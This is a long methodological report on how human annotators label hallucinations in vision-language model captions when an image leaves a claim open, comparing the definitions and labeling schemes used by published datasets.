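# Labeling visual hallucinations when the image does not settle the answer

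## What a hallucination label says, and four ways an image can leave it open

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video as input, usually with text, and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about documents and describe what is in front of a camera to someone who cannot see it. The text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false or made up, and researchers call those parts hallucinations. Researchers still rely heavily on human annotators, who look at the image, read the model's text and mark the hallucinations.

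The annotator judges each claim, the smallest part of the output that can be checked against the image on its own. "A man in a red coat is waiting for a bus" contains five claims: there is a man, he wears a coat, the coat is red, he is waiting, and he is waiting for a bus. An annotator may be sure about the coat but have no way to check the bus. Projects differ in how finely they divide the output. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, built a dataset called SHEEP from 20,000 answers to questions about images, and told annotators to highlight as few characters as possible, only those that a corrector would have to change.

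Other people then use the labels. Some turn them into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, and report how often each model hallucinates. Others use them to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. Developers use the reward model to train another model or to select among its outputs. The people using the labels usually get only a yes or a no and rarely learn that an annotator was unsure, so guesses go into the scores and the training as if they were confident answers.

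### Contradicted, or only unsupported

Two definitions of hallucination are in use. Under the narrow definition, a claim is a hallucination if the image contradicts it, while under the wide definition, it is a hallucination if the image does not support it. The definitions differ on claims that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. In this report, "unsupported" refers to these claims, and "contradicted" refers to claims that the image shows to be false.

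The split is older than vision-language models. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on automatic summarization, where an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source document and an "extrinsic" one adds something that may well be true but can't be verified from the document. Their own definition is narrow. Every claim is true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes hallucination as text "inconsistent" with the visual input or with established world knowledge. This adds world knowledge as a second thing to check against, and it leaves unclear whether a claim that merely goes beyond the image is inconsistent with the image.

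The wide and narrow definitions lead to different labels for the claim "This is a beach in Thailand." The example comes from the SHEEP guidelines, where the photograph shows a generic tropical beach. The annotators used the wide definition, so they were supposed to mark the claim as a hallucination, even though nothing in such a photograph contradicts it and it may be true. A benchmark that used the narrow definition would accept the claim, and the same model would get a lower hallucination rate.

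The definitions are easy to mix by accident. Mickus and colleagues also had an AI model label answers, using instructions that they describe as closely matching the human guidelines. But the guidelines define a hallucination as content that the image does not support, while the model's instructions first define it as information that "contradicts the image". The instructions later list "imagined actions unsupported by the image" under the label for inventions, so a careful reader could defend either verdict on the beach. A narrower definition would explain why the model missed many hallucinations that the annotators found in randomly drawn answers, but not why it raised many false alarms among answers selected for annotation, so the wording explains at most some of these errors.

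There is a reasonable case for each definition. When a model invents a location, the caption misinforms people who rely on it about what the photograph can tell them, even if the location happens to be right. But the wide definition counts a possibly true statement together with plainly false ones, and a reader cannot separate them in the resulting score. Liu and colleagues prefer that evaluators mark a claim nobody can evaluate as unknown or ambiguous, rather than automatically count it as a hallucination.

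A project can also reach the wide result with narrow wording. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested models on questions about details that were missing from the image or illegible. Its annotators counted an invented name or number as a hallucination, but not an answer that admitted the detail was absent, declined the request or expressed suitable uncertainty. The paper describes the invented details as contradicting the ground truth, but the ground truth here is only that the detail is missing or illegible. If a model reports a number from an unreadable license plate, the image contradicts the implied claim that the plate can be read, but it does not show that the number is wrong. Labeling such answers as hallucinations seems sound, provided the guidelines specify which of these two claims the annotator is judging.

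### What would settle the claim?

An unsupported claim can be easy to label. Under the SHEEP guidelines, the claim about the beach in Thailand has one correct label, "hallucination". A claim is indeterminate when no single label is correct, given the image and the stated guidelines. Asking what would settle a claim helps explain why it is hard to label.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. In its example, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and, if still in doubt, consults a chart. If some further method could decide the matter, the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods tried so far. If no possible inquiry could decide it, he is an absolute borderline case, and one begins to suspect that the problem lies in the concept of obesity rather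 than in the measurements. Asking whether further inquiry could settle a claim about an image distinguishes four situations.

| Why the image leaves the claim open | Example of a claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The scene had an answer, but the image does not show it | "The wine bottle is in the fridge" (the fridge is shut) | A better photograph |
| The category has a vague edge | "There is a vase on the table" (the vessel is halfway to a bowl) | A sharper definition |
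| The picture supports two readings | "This is a duck" (the drawing is the duck-rabbit) | Nothing |
| Nobody stated the standard | "The sign says OPEN" (legible only when enlarged) | A stated standard |

Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, give the example of a photograph with the question "Where is the white wine bottle?", to which one person answered "not visible". They call this visual underspecification, meaning that the information is absent from the image and anyone who answers has to infer it. If there was a bottle, there was still a fact about where it was in the kitchen, and a photograph from another angle could have shown it. Anyone who says that such a claim has "no fact of the matter" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the picture or the kitchen.

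Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify what a label is about by stating the reference world (what makes a claim true or false), the view (how much of that world the model could see) and a rule for conflicts between sources. If the reference world is the kitchen, "the wine bottle is in the fridge" is true or false, but the annotator does not know which. If the reference world is the photograph, the claim is neither true nor false. If someone later finds a second photograph showing the bottle in the open fridge, a label about the kitchen may have to change, but a label about the first photograph still stands.

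A sharper photograph would not settle whether the vessel is a vase or a bowl, because it would only show the same shape in more detail. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) uses vases and bowls, and also elevators, as examples of unclear category boundaries. When psychologists in the 1970s asked people whether an elevator is a vehicle, the subjects disagreed with one another, and individuals also gave inconsistent answers. An annotator who calls the same vessel a vase one day and a bowl another is therefore not necessarily careless.

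A guideline can end the wavering by stipulating a rule, for instance that any vessel taller than it is wide counts as a vase. But a stipulated meaning can change the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? If we declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the answer is yes, but to a different question in the same words. Likewise, labels made under the height rule correctly identify vessels that are taller than they are wide, but they do not show that a model which said "bowl" was wrong in the ordinary sense of the word. The rule may still be a good one if it is simple and does not change how clear cases are labeled.

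Before treating a category as vague, a guideline author should find out whether the relevant trade or science has already defined its boundary. For example, according to the encyclopedia, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question may seem unanswerable.

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing that can be seen as either animal. Neither a better scan nor a definition of "duck" would make it a drawing of only one. Vision-language models tend to caption such pictures as if they had a single reading. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) collected 3,320 responses to 83 of these pictures and also examined a model's internal features. Agate identified features for each of the two readings in 69 of the pictures, and in 50 of those, both sets were active at once in the part of the model that processes the image.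 The model committed to one reading later, in the part that produces the text. Changing the features in the image-processing part switched some captions from duck to rabbit, but never changed the caption for the picture that can be seen as a young or an old woman where the two readings were evenly balanced.

If an image can be read as either a duck or a rabbit, the captions "a duck" and "a rabbit" are both defensible. An annotator who sees only the rabbit will mark "duck" as an error in good faith. The guidelines can specify whether one available reading is enough to support a claim, though that does not make the duck reading more correct than the rabbit reading. In a photograph, a dark shape on a lawn may look equally like a dog and a shadow, but something was on the lawn, so a better photograph would settle the question. The question is impossible to settle only when there is no scene behind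 the picture or when the scene itself has both readings.

The remaining source of disagreement, missing instructions, is the easiest to fix. Two careful annotators can give opposite labels to a claim about a shop sign because one views the sign at its on-screen size, the other views it at four times that size, and nobody told them how far to zoom. Annotators also need to know how precise a claim must be, whether "bear" is acceptable for a teddy bear, and how much background knowledge to use. Under the SHEEP guidelines, "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, which requires an annotator to recognize the tower, but "Mexican" is not acceptable for a restaurant with no recognizable food and no other sign of its cuisine. Another project could forbid outside knowledge altogether. Unlike a stipulated meaning for "vase", a rule about zoom or background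 knowledge tells annotators how to check a claim without changing what its words mean.

Unstated standards explain much ordinary disagreement. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why ten people had given differing answers to each of about 45,000 questions about images. A reason counted if at least two of five workers chose it. The combination of question and image was ambiguous in 81.3% of cases. Differences in level of detail, such as "plane" against "Boeing", appeared in roughly 70% of cases, as did synonyms. Careless or malicious answers appeared in about 1.1%. These shares describe answers to questions, so they will not carry over exactly to hallucination labels, but they are evidence against blaming the annotator first.

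But sorting cases by cause is unreliable. More than half of those questions had three reasons at once. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues searched the ones that crowd workers had called ambiguous for a stricter kind of ambiguity, in which people answer different questions. Asked "What kind of flowers are these?", for example, some people name a species and others say "purple". They picked out 1,249 likely examples, and their annotators found only 307 ambiguous in this sense. In many of the others, the image lacked the needed information, or the image was unclear but the question was clear. The distinction is still worth the effort because extra annotators can outvote a mistake, but they may never agree if they are answering different questions.

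Knowing why an image leaves a claim open also helps in deciding how to resolve it. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggested that a user retake a poor image but reword an ambiguous question. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's uncertainty, which may come from the image, the text or the way the two fit together, and may call for a new photograph, a new question or a human decision. The paper treats missing evidence as a problem of fit between image and question, since a sharp photograph may not contain what someone asked about. Annotators can seldom get a new photograph, but asking what would settle the claim is still useful because it separates problems the guideline author can fix, such as a missing definition or an unstated standard, from those the author can't, such as not being able to see inside a shut fridge.

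### Forcing a yes or no on a borderline case

Suppose the vessel really is halfway between a vase and a bowl, the guidelines define neither term, and the annotator must answer yes or no to "there is a vase on the table". The value of that answer depends on what vagueness is, which philosophers disagree about.

According to the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, vagueness is a form of ignorance. On this view, the way people use the word "vase" fixes a sharp line between vases and other things, but we cannot find out where it runs. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Sorites Paradox" (1997, revised 2025) applies this to a borderline shade of blue: someone who classifies it correctly does so by luck, because a shade that looks the same may lie on the other side of the line. A forced label on the vessel would then be right or wrong, but nobody could know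 which. If two annotators disagreed, one of them would be mistaken, and a review could not establish who.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, considers all the acceptable ways of making "vase" precise and denies that there is a hidden line. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, and false if it is false on all of them. "This is a vase" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither, and an annotator who must choose will overstate the case with either answer. But "It is a vase or it is not a vase" is true on all of them. A supervisor who insists that it must be one or the other is right, but that doesn't tell the annotator which label to choose.

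On both accounts, a forced answer here is poor evidence that the model made an error. They differ over whether someone must be wrong when annotators disagree. Égré allows for permissible disagreement, in which people set the threshold of a vague word at different points and nobody is wrong. Égré cites the mathematician Émile Borel, who held in 1907 that questions about words like "heap" are badly put if they demand a yes or no, and who proposed a smooth curve in place of a sharp cutoff. In Égré's version for "tall", the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the curve gives the probability that a man's height exceeds it. The probability is 50% for a man of 180 cm and about 84% for one of 185 cm. If annotators behaved this way, an even split over the man of 180 cm would be expected and would not be a sign of bad work. Annotators working from a photograph are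 also uncertain of the man's height, because they cannot measure him. Égré thinks vagueness in words is best described by combining uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the threshold.

A third label such as "borderline" would spare annotators the forced choice, but its edges are vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to twilight, which lies between day and night and has no clear beginning. Not everyone will want to use the label, either. The same entry cites evidence from the philosopher Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, so a firm answer on a borderline item does not by itself show that an annotator has misunderstood the word.

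## Choosing the labels: yes or no, three-way and graded schemes

A guideline author has to decide how to split the output into claims, what the label measures, which labels annotators may choose from, and what they should do when in doubt. The last decision is easy to neglect. Two projects with the same two labels will score the same caption differently if one tells annotators to mark whatever they cannot check and the other gives no instruction for such cases.

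Suppose a photograph shows a child from behind, with the mouth out of view, and the caption says "The child is smiling." *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives this example in its annotator instructions for HAT, a set of 490 machine-written captions in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. The correct label depends on the scheme, and some published schemes allow two different labels for this caption.

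### Splitting the output and deciding what the label measures

The larger the unit being labeled, the more often a doubtful claim shares a label with a clear one. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 104,000 sentences about images, focuses on one label per sentence, partly because annotators are more subjective when marking the exact words at fault. But "The child is smiling and holds a red balloon" then gets a single label, even if the balloon is plainly blue and the child's face is out of view.

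One remedy is to rank the labels by priority. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators checked claims from AI-written answers against news articles. They identified the parts of each claim by asking what must be true for the whole claim to be true. "As of 2021, India overtook China as the country with the largest population" has three parts: India became the most populous country, this had happened as of 2021, and China held the position before. If the articles refute one part, the whole claim counts as refuted, regardless of the other parts. Unresolved conflicts in the evidence take second priority, and missing support comes last. Under this rule, the sentence about the balloon is refuted and the doubt about the smile is not recorded, whereas splitting the sentence before labeling it would record both.

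Splitting captions into claims introduces its own errors. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) had an AI model extract claims from captions without seeing the images. Annotators checked the claims against the caption text, also without seeing the images. In 95.5% of judgments on the main caption set, they confirmed that the caption made the claim, but in 86.5% they confirmed that the claim contained only one fact. Other projects could copy this check, since an annotator given two facts as one claim may be unsure only because the facts weren't separated.

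The next decision is whether to label a claim by what is true of the scene or only by what the photograph supports, as with the wine bottle in the shut fridge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) applies the first standard to 900 written answers to questions. It counts an answer as hallucinated if the reference text contradicts one of the answer's specific claims, or if the reference text doesn't settle the claim and outside sources show it to be false. An annotator applying this rule to the photograph could look for another picture of the same child. Metropolitansky and Larson applied the second standard, telling annotators to choose "insufficient evidence" for the claim that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States if the articles did not mention it.

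Some instructions leave open how to label a claim that the image doesn't settle. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), annotators looked for segments that were "wrong / conflicting / irrelevant regarding the image", with several captions and a list of object locations to help them. If a segment describes a child as smiling but the child's face isn't visible, it doesn't conflict with the photograph and is hardly irrelevant to it. Whether it is "wrong" depends on whether annotators judge it against the child's actual expression or against what the photograph shows.

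### Two labels and a rule for doubt

A yes-or-no scheme can handle a smile that annotators cannot see if it has a rule for such cases. The HAT annotators clicked on every noun, verb, adjective or number that the image did not necessarily support. Their instructions told them to also select any word, such as "smiling", when they could not tell whether the image supported it. The claim is therefore labeled unsupported rather than indeterminate, because the guidelines allow only one answer.

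The drawback is that the record no longer shows what kind of failure occurred. "Smiling" gets the same mark here as it would if the photograph showed a child in tears. The HAT interface also conflicts with the rule. The prompt above the caption reads "Select any incorrect words", and the other option is a button labeled "Caption is correct". An annotator who has forgotten the instructions could easily leave "smiling" unmarked, because nothing in the image shows that it is incorrect. The interface's wording should match the rule.

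Annotators who aren't told how to label uncertain cases have to make up their own rule. *ZINA*, which presents a method for detecting and correcting hallucinations, draws on 6,854 machine-written descriptions and 211 annotators. The annotators sorted errors into six types, such as wrong objects, numbers or attributes, and had no way to record doubt. The examples in their instructions are all contradictions, such as a caption that mentions two apples when the picture shows three. But the AI model that does the same job is prompted to find any word "NOT supported by the image", which includes words the image can't confirm. The human annotators have to guess whether such words are errors. If half of them mark a word and half don't, the disagreement looks like carelessness, even though the instructions caused it.

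Captions can also express doubt, as in "the child may be smiling". Petryk and colleagues' automatic measure, also called ALOHa, ignores objects that a caption calls merely possible, and for "a fork or a knife" it counts only the better match. Mickus and colleagues instead had annotators judge the claim without the hedge. Guidelines need a rule for hedged captions, whichever labels they use, because annotators can easily confuse the caption's doubt with their own.

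### Adding a third label

An early attempt to make room for doubt came from Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 images. Annotators divided each description into segments and gave each segment one of four labels:

- **Accurate:** the objects exist, and the image bears out their descriptions and relationships.
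- **Inaccurate:** the objects do not exist, their descriptions are wrong, or an interpretation of the scene is implausible.
- **Analysis:** the segment interprets the scene and is subjective, with no visual grounding in the image.
- **Unsure:** a last resort for annotators who cannot choose one of the other three.

"The child is enjoying the afternoon" would probably be labeled Analysis. "The child is smiling" describes a visual feature that is out of view, so it fits none of the first three labels well and is labeled Unsure.

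Later processing removed much of this detail. To get one label per sentence for training, Gunjal and colleagues counted any sentence with an Unsure segment as inaccurate. In the two-label version of the data, they also merged Analysis into Accurate. This grouped Unsure with errors and Analysis with correct statements, although both labels cover text that the image cannot confirm. A caption could therefore do better by claiming that the child is happy, if that is labeled Analysis, than by claiming that the child is smiling, if that is labeled Unsure.

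M-HalDetect also treated unmarked words as accurate by default, and annotators could skip a few words when a sentence contained many segments. This saves time, but an annotator who hesitated over "smiling" and moved on leaves the same record as one who saw the smile. Requiring an explicit answer for every claim takes more clicks but avoids this problem.

For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues reduced M-HalDetect's labels to "correct", "incorrect" and "unknown". A sentence is incorrect if any part of it fails to describe the image correctly. Annotators label it unknown when they cannot tell whether it is correct, for instance because the object is too small to recognize or the sentence is about a smell or the wind. The unseen smile is therefore unknown. Saito and colleagues exclude unknown sentences from the evaluation, so the published totals contain only 87,500 correct and 16,800 incorrect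 sentences. This protects the benchmark from unreliable labels, but models are not penalized for describing faces nobody can see.

Visual entailment, a research task adapted from work on text, treats the image as a premise and has three labels for a sentence about it. "Entailment" means that the image shows the sentence to be true, "contradiction" means that it shows the sentence to be false, and "neutral" means that it does neither. If a photograph shows a child's head only from behind, the claim that the child is smiling is neutral. "Neutral" describes how the image relates to the claim, while "unsure" describes the annotator. An annotator can therefore choose "neutral" and be completely sure that the photograph neither shows a smile nor rules one out.

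A separate neutral label also lets a project postpone the choice between the narrow and wide definitions of hallucination. The narrow rate counts only contradictions, and the wide rate adds neutral claims. If annotators use a single merged label, separating the two kinds of claim later means annotating everything again. Metropolitansky and Larson kept the labels separate during annotation, then merged refuted claims and claims with insufficient evidence into "Not Fully Supported" for the evaluation. Their annotators chose among five labels: "all parts are supported", "at least one part is refuted", "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", "insufficient evidence" and "I don't understand the claim".

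A third label does not help if its definition overlaps with another one. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on statements about images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Annotators who checked a sample of the statements were to choose "Incorrect" when visual evidence was absent, and "Unsure" when the image was ambiguous because of, for example, blur, occlusion or low resolution. Both labels fit the smile, because the evidence for it is absent and the child's own head is what blocks the view. Oh and colleagues gave their AI judges a rule with the same overlap. The judges were to answer "no" if the image contradicts the claim or lacks visible support for it, and "uncertain" if, among other things, the question concerns something occluded. One more sentence would fix either rule, for example: "If the relevant part is completely out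 of view, choose 'no'."

### Graded scales

When annotators use a scale from 1 to 5 to record doubt, a middle score can mean several things. *VeriSciQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific figures, had annotators rate factual correctness on such a scale. A 1 means completely incorrect or contradicted by the figure, a 5 means completely correct, and a 3 means "Ambiguous or partially correct". A half-right answer therefore gets the same score as one that nobody can assess. The guidelines also give a 1 to any question about something the figure does not contain. If a project used this scale for photographs, one annotator could give the claim that someone is smiling a 3 because the expression is ambiguous, and another could give it a 1 because the photograph shows no mouth. Averaging their scores would give a 2, which matches neither judgment.

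Scores from automatic measures also need careful interpretation. ALOHa gives each object in a caption a score from 0 to 1 according to how closely it matches an object in human-written captions or in the output of an object detector. It is meant to penalize "wolf" less than "potato" when the picture shows a dog. In one example, a caption calls a woman a mother although nothing in the image shows that she is one. ALOHa matches "mother" to "person" and returns 0.5. This score measures how similar the two words are, not the probability that the woman is a mother or the strength of the evidence that she is.

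A graded scale is useful when it measures one thing, such as warrant, which is how strongly the visible evidence supports a claim. Warrant comes in degrees. A child seen from behind with both arms in the air beside a birthday cake gives more reason to expect a smile than a child standing alone at a bus stop. Annotators should then use the scale to rate only the strength of the evidence, and judge correctness in a separate question. Collecting yes-or-no answers from many annotators also produces a graded label, but it measures how their answers are split, which may have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

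### The unseen smile under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to "The child is smiling". Two of the schemes were written for news articles and scientific figures, so those rows extend their rules to a photograph.

| Scheme | Label for "smiling" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| HAT (Petryk and colleagues) | Hallucinated | Annotators select a word if they cannot tell |
| SHEEP (Mickus and colleagues) | Hallucinated, unless other cues make it a plausible inference | The claim goes beyond what the image supports |
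| *ZINA* | Probably unmarked | The examples cover only contradictions |
| M-HalDetect (Gunjal and colleagues) | Unsure, later inaccurate | No other label fits |
| HalDec-Bench (Saito and colleagues) | Unknown, later excluded | Nobody can determine whether it is correct |
| Visual entailment | Neutral | The image shows neither a smile nor its absence |
| VeriTrail (Metropolitansky and Larson) | Insufficient evidence, later "Not Fully Supported" | The source neither supports nor refutes it |
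| Mousi and colleagues | Incorrect or Unsure | The evidence is absent, and the head blocks the view |
| AI judges (Oh and colleagues) | No or uncertain | The same overlap |
| *VeriSciQA* | 1 or 3 | The feature is missing from the image, or the claim is ambiguous |

Depending on the dataset, the same four-word sentence can thus count as an error, go unflagged or be excluded. Hallucination rates from these datasets are comparable only if such claims are rare, and at least one human check suggests they are common.

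### How much doubt a single label can hide

Oh and colleagues studied captions that AI models had written for existing image collections. Developers use these captioned collections to train image generators. Besides the AI judges, seven volunteers judged claims from four sets of captions. The volunteers made 217 judgments on 137 claims, without knowing which set a claim came from or what the AI judges had answered.

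| Caption set | Judgments | Yes | Uncertain | No | Uncertain or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New captions by Oh and colleagues | 111 | 78.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 70.2% | 21.3% | 4.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| PixelProse | 39 | 59.0% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.5% |

The remaining judgments were "not visual" or "prefer not to answer". Across all four sets, the volunteers chose "uncertain" 46 times and "no" only 9 times, so the treatment of "uncertain" affects the result more than the clear errors do. If only "no" counts as a hallucination, the new captions have none, and PixelProse, the worst set, has them in 15.4% of judgments. If "uncertain" counts too, the figures are 19.8% and 38.5%. The order of the four sets is the same either way.

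The sample is small, some claims appear in it twice, and Oh and colleagues deliberately included enough claims of each type, such as lighting, camera angle and visible text, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often annotators would be uncertain about an average caption. Still, "uncertain" was more common than "no" in every set, including the one with the most errors.

The AI judges chose "uncertain" much less often than the volunteers did. The published shares of "yes" and "no" answers imply that neither judge chose it for more than about 6% of the claims of any type, in either the new captions or the older ones. This comparison is rough because the judges' shares cover a far larger and differently composed sample. Oh and colleagues also report that the two judges agreed with human labels about 84% to 85% of the time, but they calculated this on 43 claims with a resolved human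 label, so it is weak evidence about the other claims, which may well include the most doubtful ones.

A single "uncertain" label does not record why someone was uncertain. For the new captions, the volunteers answered "yes" to all 16 camera claims but to only 6 of the 13 lighting claims. Nobody answered "no" for this set, so the other seven lighting judgments were "uncertain" or one of the two rarer options. The volunteers may have been unable to see where the light came from, or they may have seen the light clearly but not known whether to call it "soft", and the recorded answers do not distinguish between these explanations.

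"Unsure" can mean at least three things. The face may be too small for the annotator to read, though a colleague with a larger screen might do better. The image may not show enough for anyone to tell, as with the child seen from behind. Or the face may be in full view with the corners of the mouth slightly raised, so that the answer depends on what counts as a smile. A second opinion helps in the first case, is pointless in the second, and in the third may only add another person's definition. HalDec-Bench's "unknown" mixes the first two cases, since it covers objects too small to recognize as well as smells.

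### Agreement falls where annotators report doubt

Metropolitansky and Larson recorded annotators' doubt separately from the label. Annotators chose one of the five labels and could also enter TRUE in an "Uncertain" column for any reason. The instructions stated that this carried no penalty and gave two example reasons: the evidence might be too weak to be sure of, or the annotator might have misread the claim. Further columns held quotations from the articles and optional comments.

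Five annotators, one of them an author, labeled 560 claims. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Nobody uncertain, or high certainty | Someone uncertain, or low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail (Metropolitansky and Larson) | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| AmbiFC, as they cite it | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Over all the VeriTrail claims, alpha was 0.49. In AmbiFC, a fact-checking dataset from 2024, annotators also reported their uncertainty, but they worked with passages of at most 20 sentences, while the VeriTrail annotators had nine or ten articles for each claim. The gap in agreement between certain and uncertain claims is similar in both datasets. Both consist of text, so the exact figures will not carry over to images. But agreement is very likely to be lower for uncertain labels there too, since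 a person who hesitates over a photograph is probably looking at something that others see differently.

Annotators expressed doubt more often through the flag than through the labels. At least one annotator flagged uncertainty on 44% of the claims. With five annotators per claim, at least about 9% of individual judgments were flagged. Only 1.6% of the labels were "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution", and another 1.6% were "I don't understand the claim". The final labels were 74% "Fully Supported" and 26% "Not Fully Supported", with no claims left inconclusive, so they don't show that annotators had doubts about any of them.

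A claim without a flag is not necessarily clear, because agreement was well short of perfect even where nobody reported doubt. The paper's review of the disagreements found both mistakes and reasonable differences of interpretation. A flag therefore helps identify which claims to check, but someone still has to work out what is wrong with each one.

### Asking about truth, warrant and the reason for doubt

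One way to address these problems is to ask up to three short questions about each claim. Nobody in the studies above tested this exact combination, but its parts have precedents. Metropolitansky and Larson kept the label, the doubt and the comments separate. Mousi and colleagues asked separately whether the image supported a statement and whether judging it required the image.

1. **Truth.** Does the image show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or leave it open?
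2. **Warrant, if the claim is open.** How strongly does the visible evidence, with ordinary background knowledge, support it: strongly, weakly or not at all?
3. **Reason for doubt, if the claim is open.** Why does the image not settle it?

For the child at the bus stop, the answers are "open", "not at all" and "the image does not show it". For the child with raised arms beside the cake, the second answer may be "weakly" or even "strongly", while the other two stay the same.

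The third question is the most useful one for the guideline author, because each answer leads to a different next step.

| Reason for doubt | How it could arise with the smile | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot tell, but someone else might | The face is small on this annotator's screen | Ask another annotator |
| The image does not show it | The child faces away | Keep the claim as open |
| It depends on what a word means | The corners of the mouth are slightly raised | Define "smiling", or accept both answers |
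| The picture has two readings | In a drawing, the same line could be a mouth or the edge of a scarf | Accept both readings |
| The guidelines do not say how to check | The smile is visible only at four times the normal size | Add a rule about zooming |

Annotators should be able to choose more than one reason. Bhattacharya and colleagues' questions often had several, so a form that accepts only one would force annotators to make a new guess about which to choose.

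The separate answers can reproduce most of the simpler schemes. Counting only false claims gives the narrow hallucination rate. Adding every open claim gives a result close to the HAT rule, and excluding the open claims gives one close to HalDec-Bench. A project that wants to accept well-founded inferences can add only the open claims with weak or no warrant. A project can also publish several of these rates from one round of annotation, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the treatment of open claims.

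The extra questions take time. In Oh and colleagues' human check, about 21% of the judgments were "uncertain". If each of those had led to two more questions, 100 claims would have required about 142 answers. Working time could increase by a larger proportion, since doubtful claims usually take longer to judge.

Annotators may also learn to avoid the follow-up questions. If "open" leads to two more questions and "true" leads to the next claim, a tired annotator who is paid per claim has a reason to choose "true". One solution is to require some work for the other answers. Metropolitansky and Larson asked for a quotation whenever an annotator chose "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting". With images, annotators could draw a box around the part that settles the claim, which would also make it harder to confirm a smile when the face isn't in the image. Paying by the hour would also help.

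The opposite risk is that annotators use "open" to avoid difficult work. This is presumably why Gunjal and colleagues made Unsure a last resort and why Mousi and colleagues discouraged it outside cases of real ambiguity. But annotators who are discouraged from reporting doubt may guess instead, and their guesses look like confident answers. It seems better to let annotators report doubt freely, ask them for a reason, and check the work of anyone who reports it far more often than other annotators do on the same items.

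Finer labels are also harder to apply consistently. Saito and colleagues warn that subjectivity is a larger problem when annotators locate an error or name its type than when they judge a whole sentence. When Mousi and colleagues checked agreement between annotators, the chance-corrected score was an almost perfect 0.996 for whether a statement required the image, but only 0.741 for whether the image supported it. The first question was unusually easy because the researchers had already removed items that two AI models could answer without the image. Still, the gap shows that agreement has to be measured separately for each question, since a single score for the whole form could hide a question that annotators answer almost at random.

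Annotators are likely to be least consistent when labeling the reasons for doubt, given how poorly Stengel-Eskin and colleagues managed to isolate one kind of ambiguity. A pilot can show which reasons annotators can tell apart. *ZINA* tested its error types on 200 samples and added a category for numbers after feedback from annotators. Saito and colleagues began with five annotators and 100 images. If annotators in a pilot regularly confuse "the image does not show it" with "I cannot tell", the scheme's designer can give clearer examples or merge the two labels.

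A large project can label every claim "true", "false" or "open" and ask the other two questions, about warrant and reasons, only for a random sample of the open claims. A few hundred sampled claims should be enough to reveal a missing definition or an unstated rule about zooming. The sample won't show why a particular claim outside it was left open, so a benchmark that scores doubtful items individually still needs all three answers for each of them.

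## Judging claims about hidden, cropped and out-of-frame things

In a photograph, some objects hide others, the frame cuts some off, and most of the surroundings lie outside the picture. Captions mention these things anyway, often correctly, so annotators need a rule for how far a claim may go beyond what they can see.

Suppose a photograph shows the roof and windows of a car above a hedge. "There is a car behind the hedge" is true, because the visible part is enough to identify a car. Suppose another photograph shows a woman holding a taut leash that disappears behind a parked van. No part of a dog is visible, but the leash makes one likely, so "She is walking a dog" is open with strong warrant. If the caption adds that she is near a café, and nothing in the picture points to a café, that claim is open with no warrant.

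An object that the frame cuts off can be treated like the car. The front half of a bus is enough to identify a bus, but not to tell whether anyone is getting off at the back. A sign with an arrow and the word "café" would also imply a café beyond the frame, as the leash implies a dog. The label therefore depends more on whether something visible points to the missing thing than on where that thing is.

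Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, used a similar rule for ClueProbe, a benchmark of 1,721 questions about short videos. A question is Answerable if the video shows the answer in the detail the question asks for. Otherwise, it is Guessable if a visible clue that another viewer could verify narrows the answer to a few candidates. All other questions are Unanswerable. For each Guessable question, annotators also had to record their guess and the clue behind it. Two annotators independently labeled 60 questions and agreed on 57. The sample is small, but if it had the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, they would have agreed on only about 21 by chance.

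### Why people feel they saw the hidden part

When something covers part of an object, people still perceive the object as whole, which psychologists call amodal completion. A cat behind a picket fence, for example, looks like one cat rather than several strips of fur. This takes no effort, so an annotator may not notice filling in the hidden part and may sincerely report having seen it.

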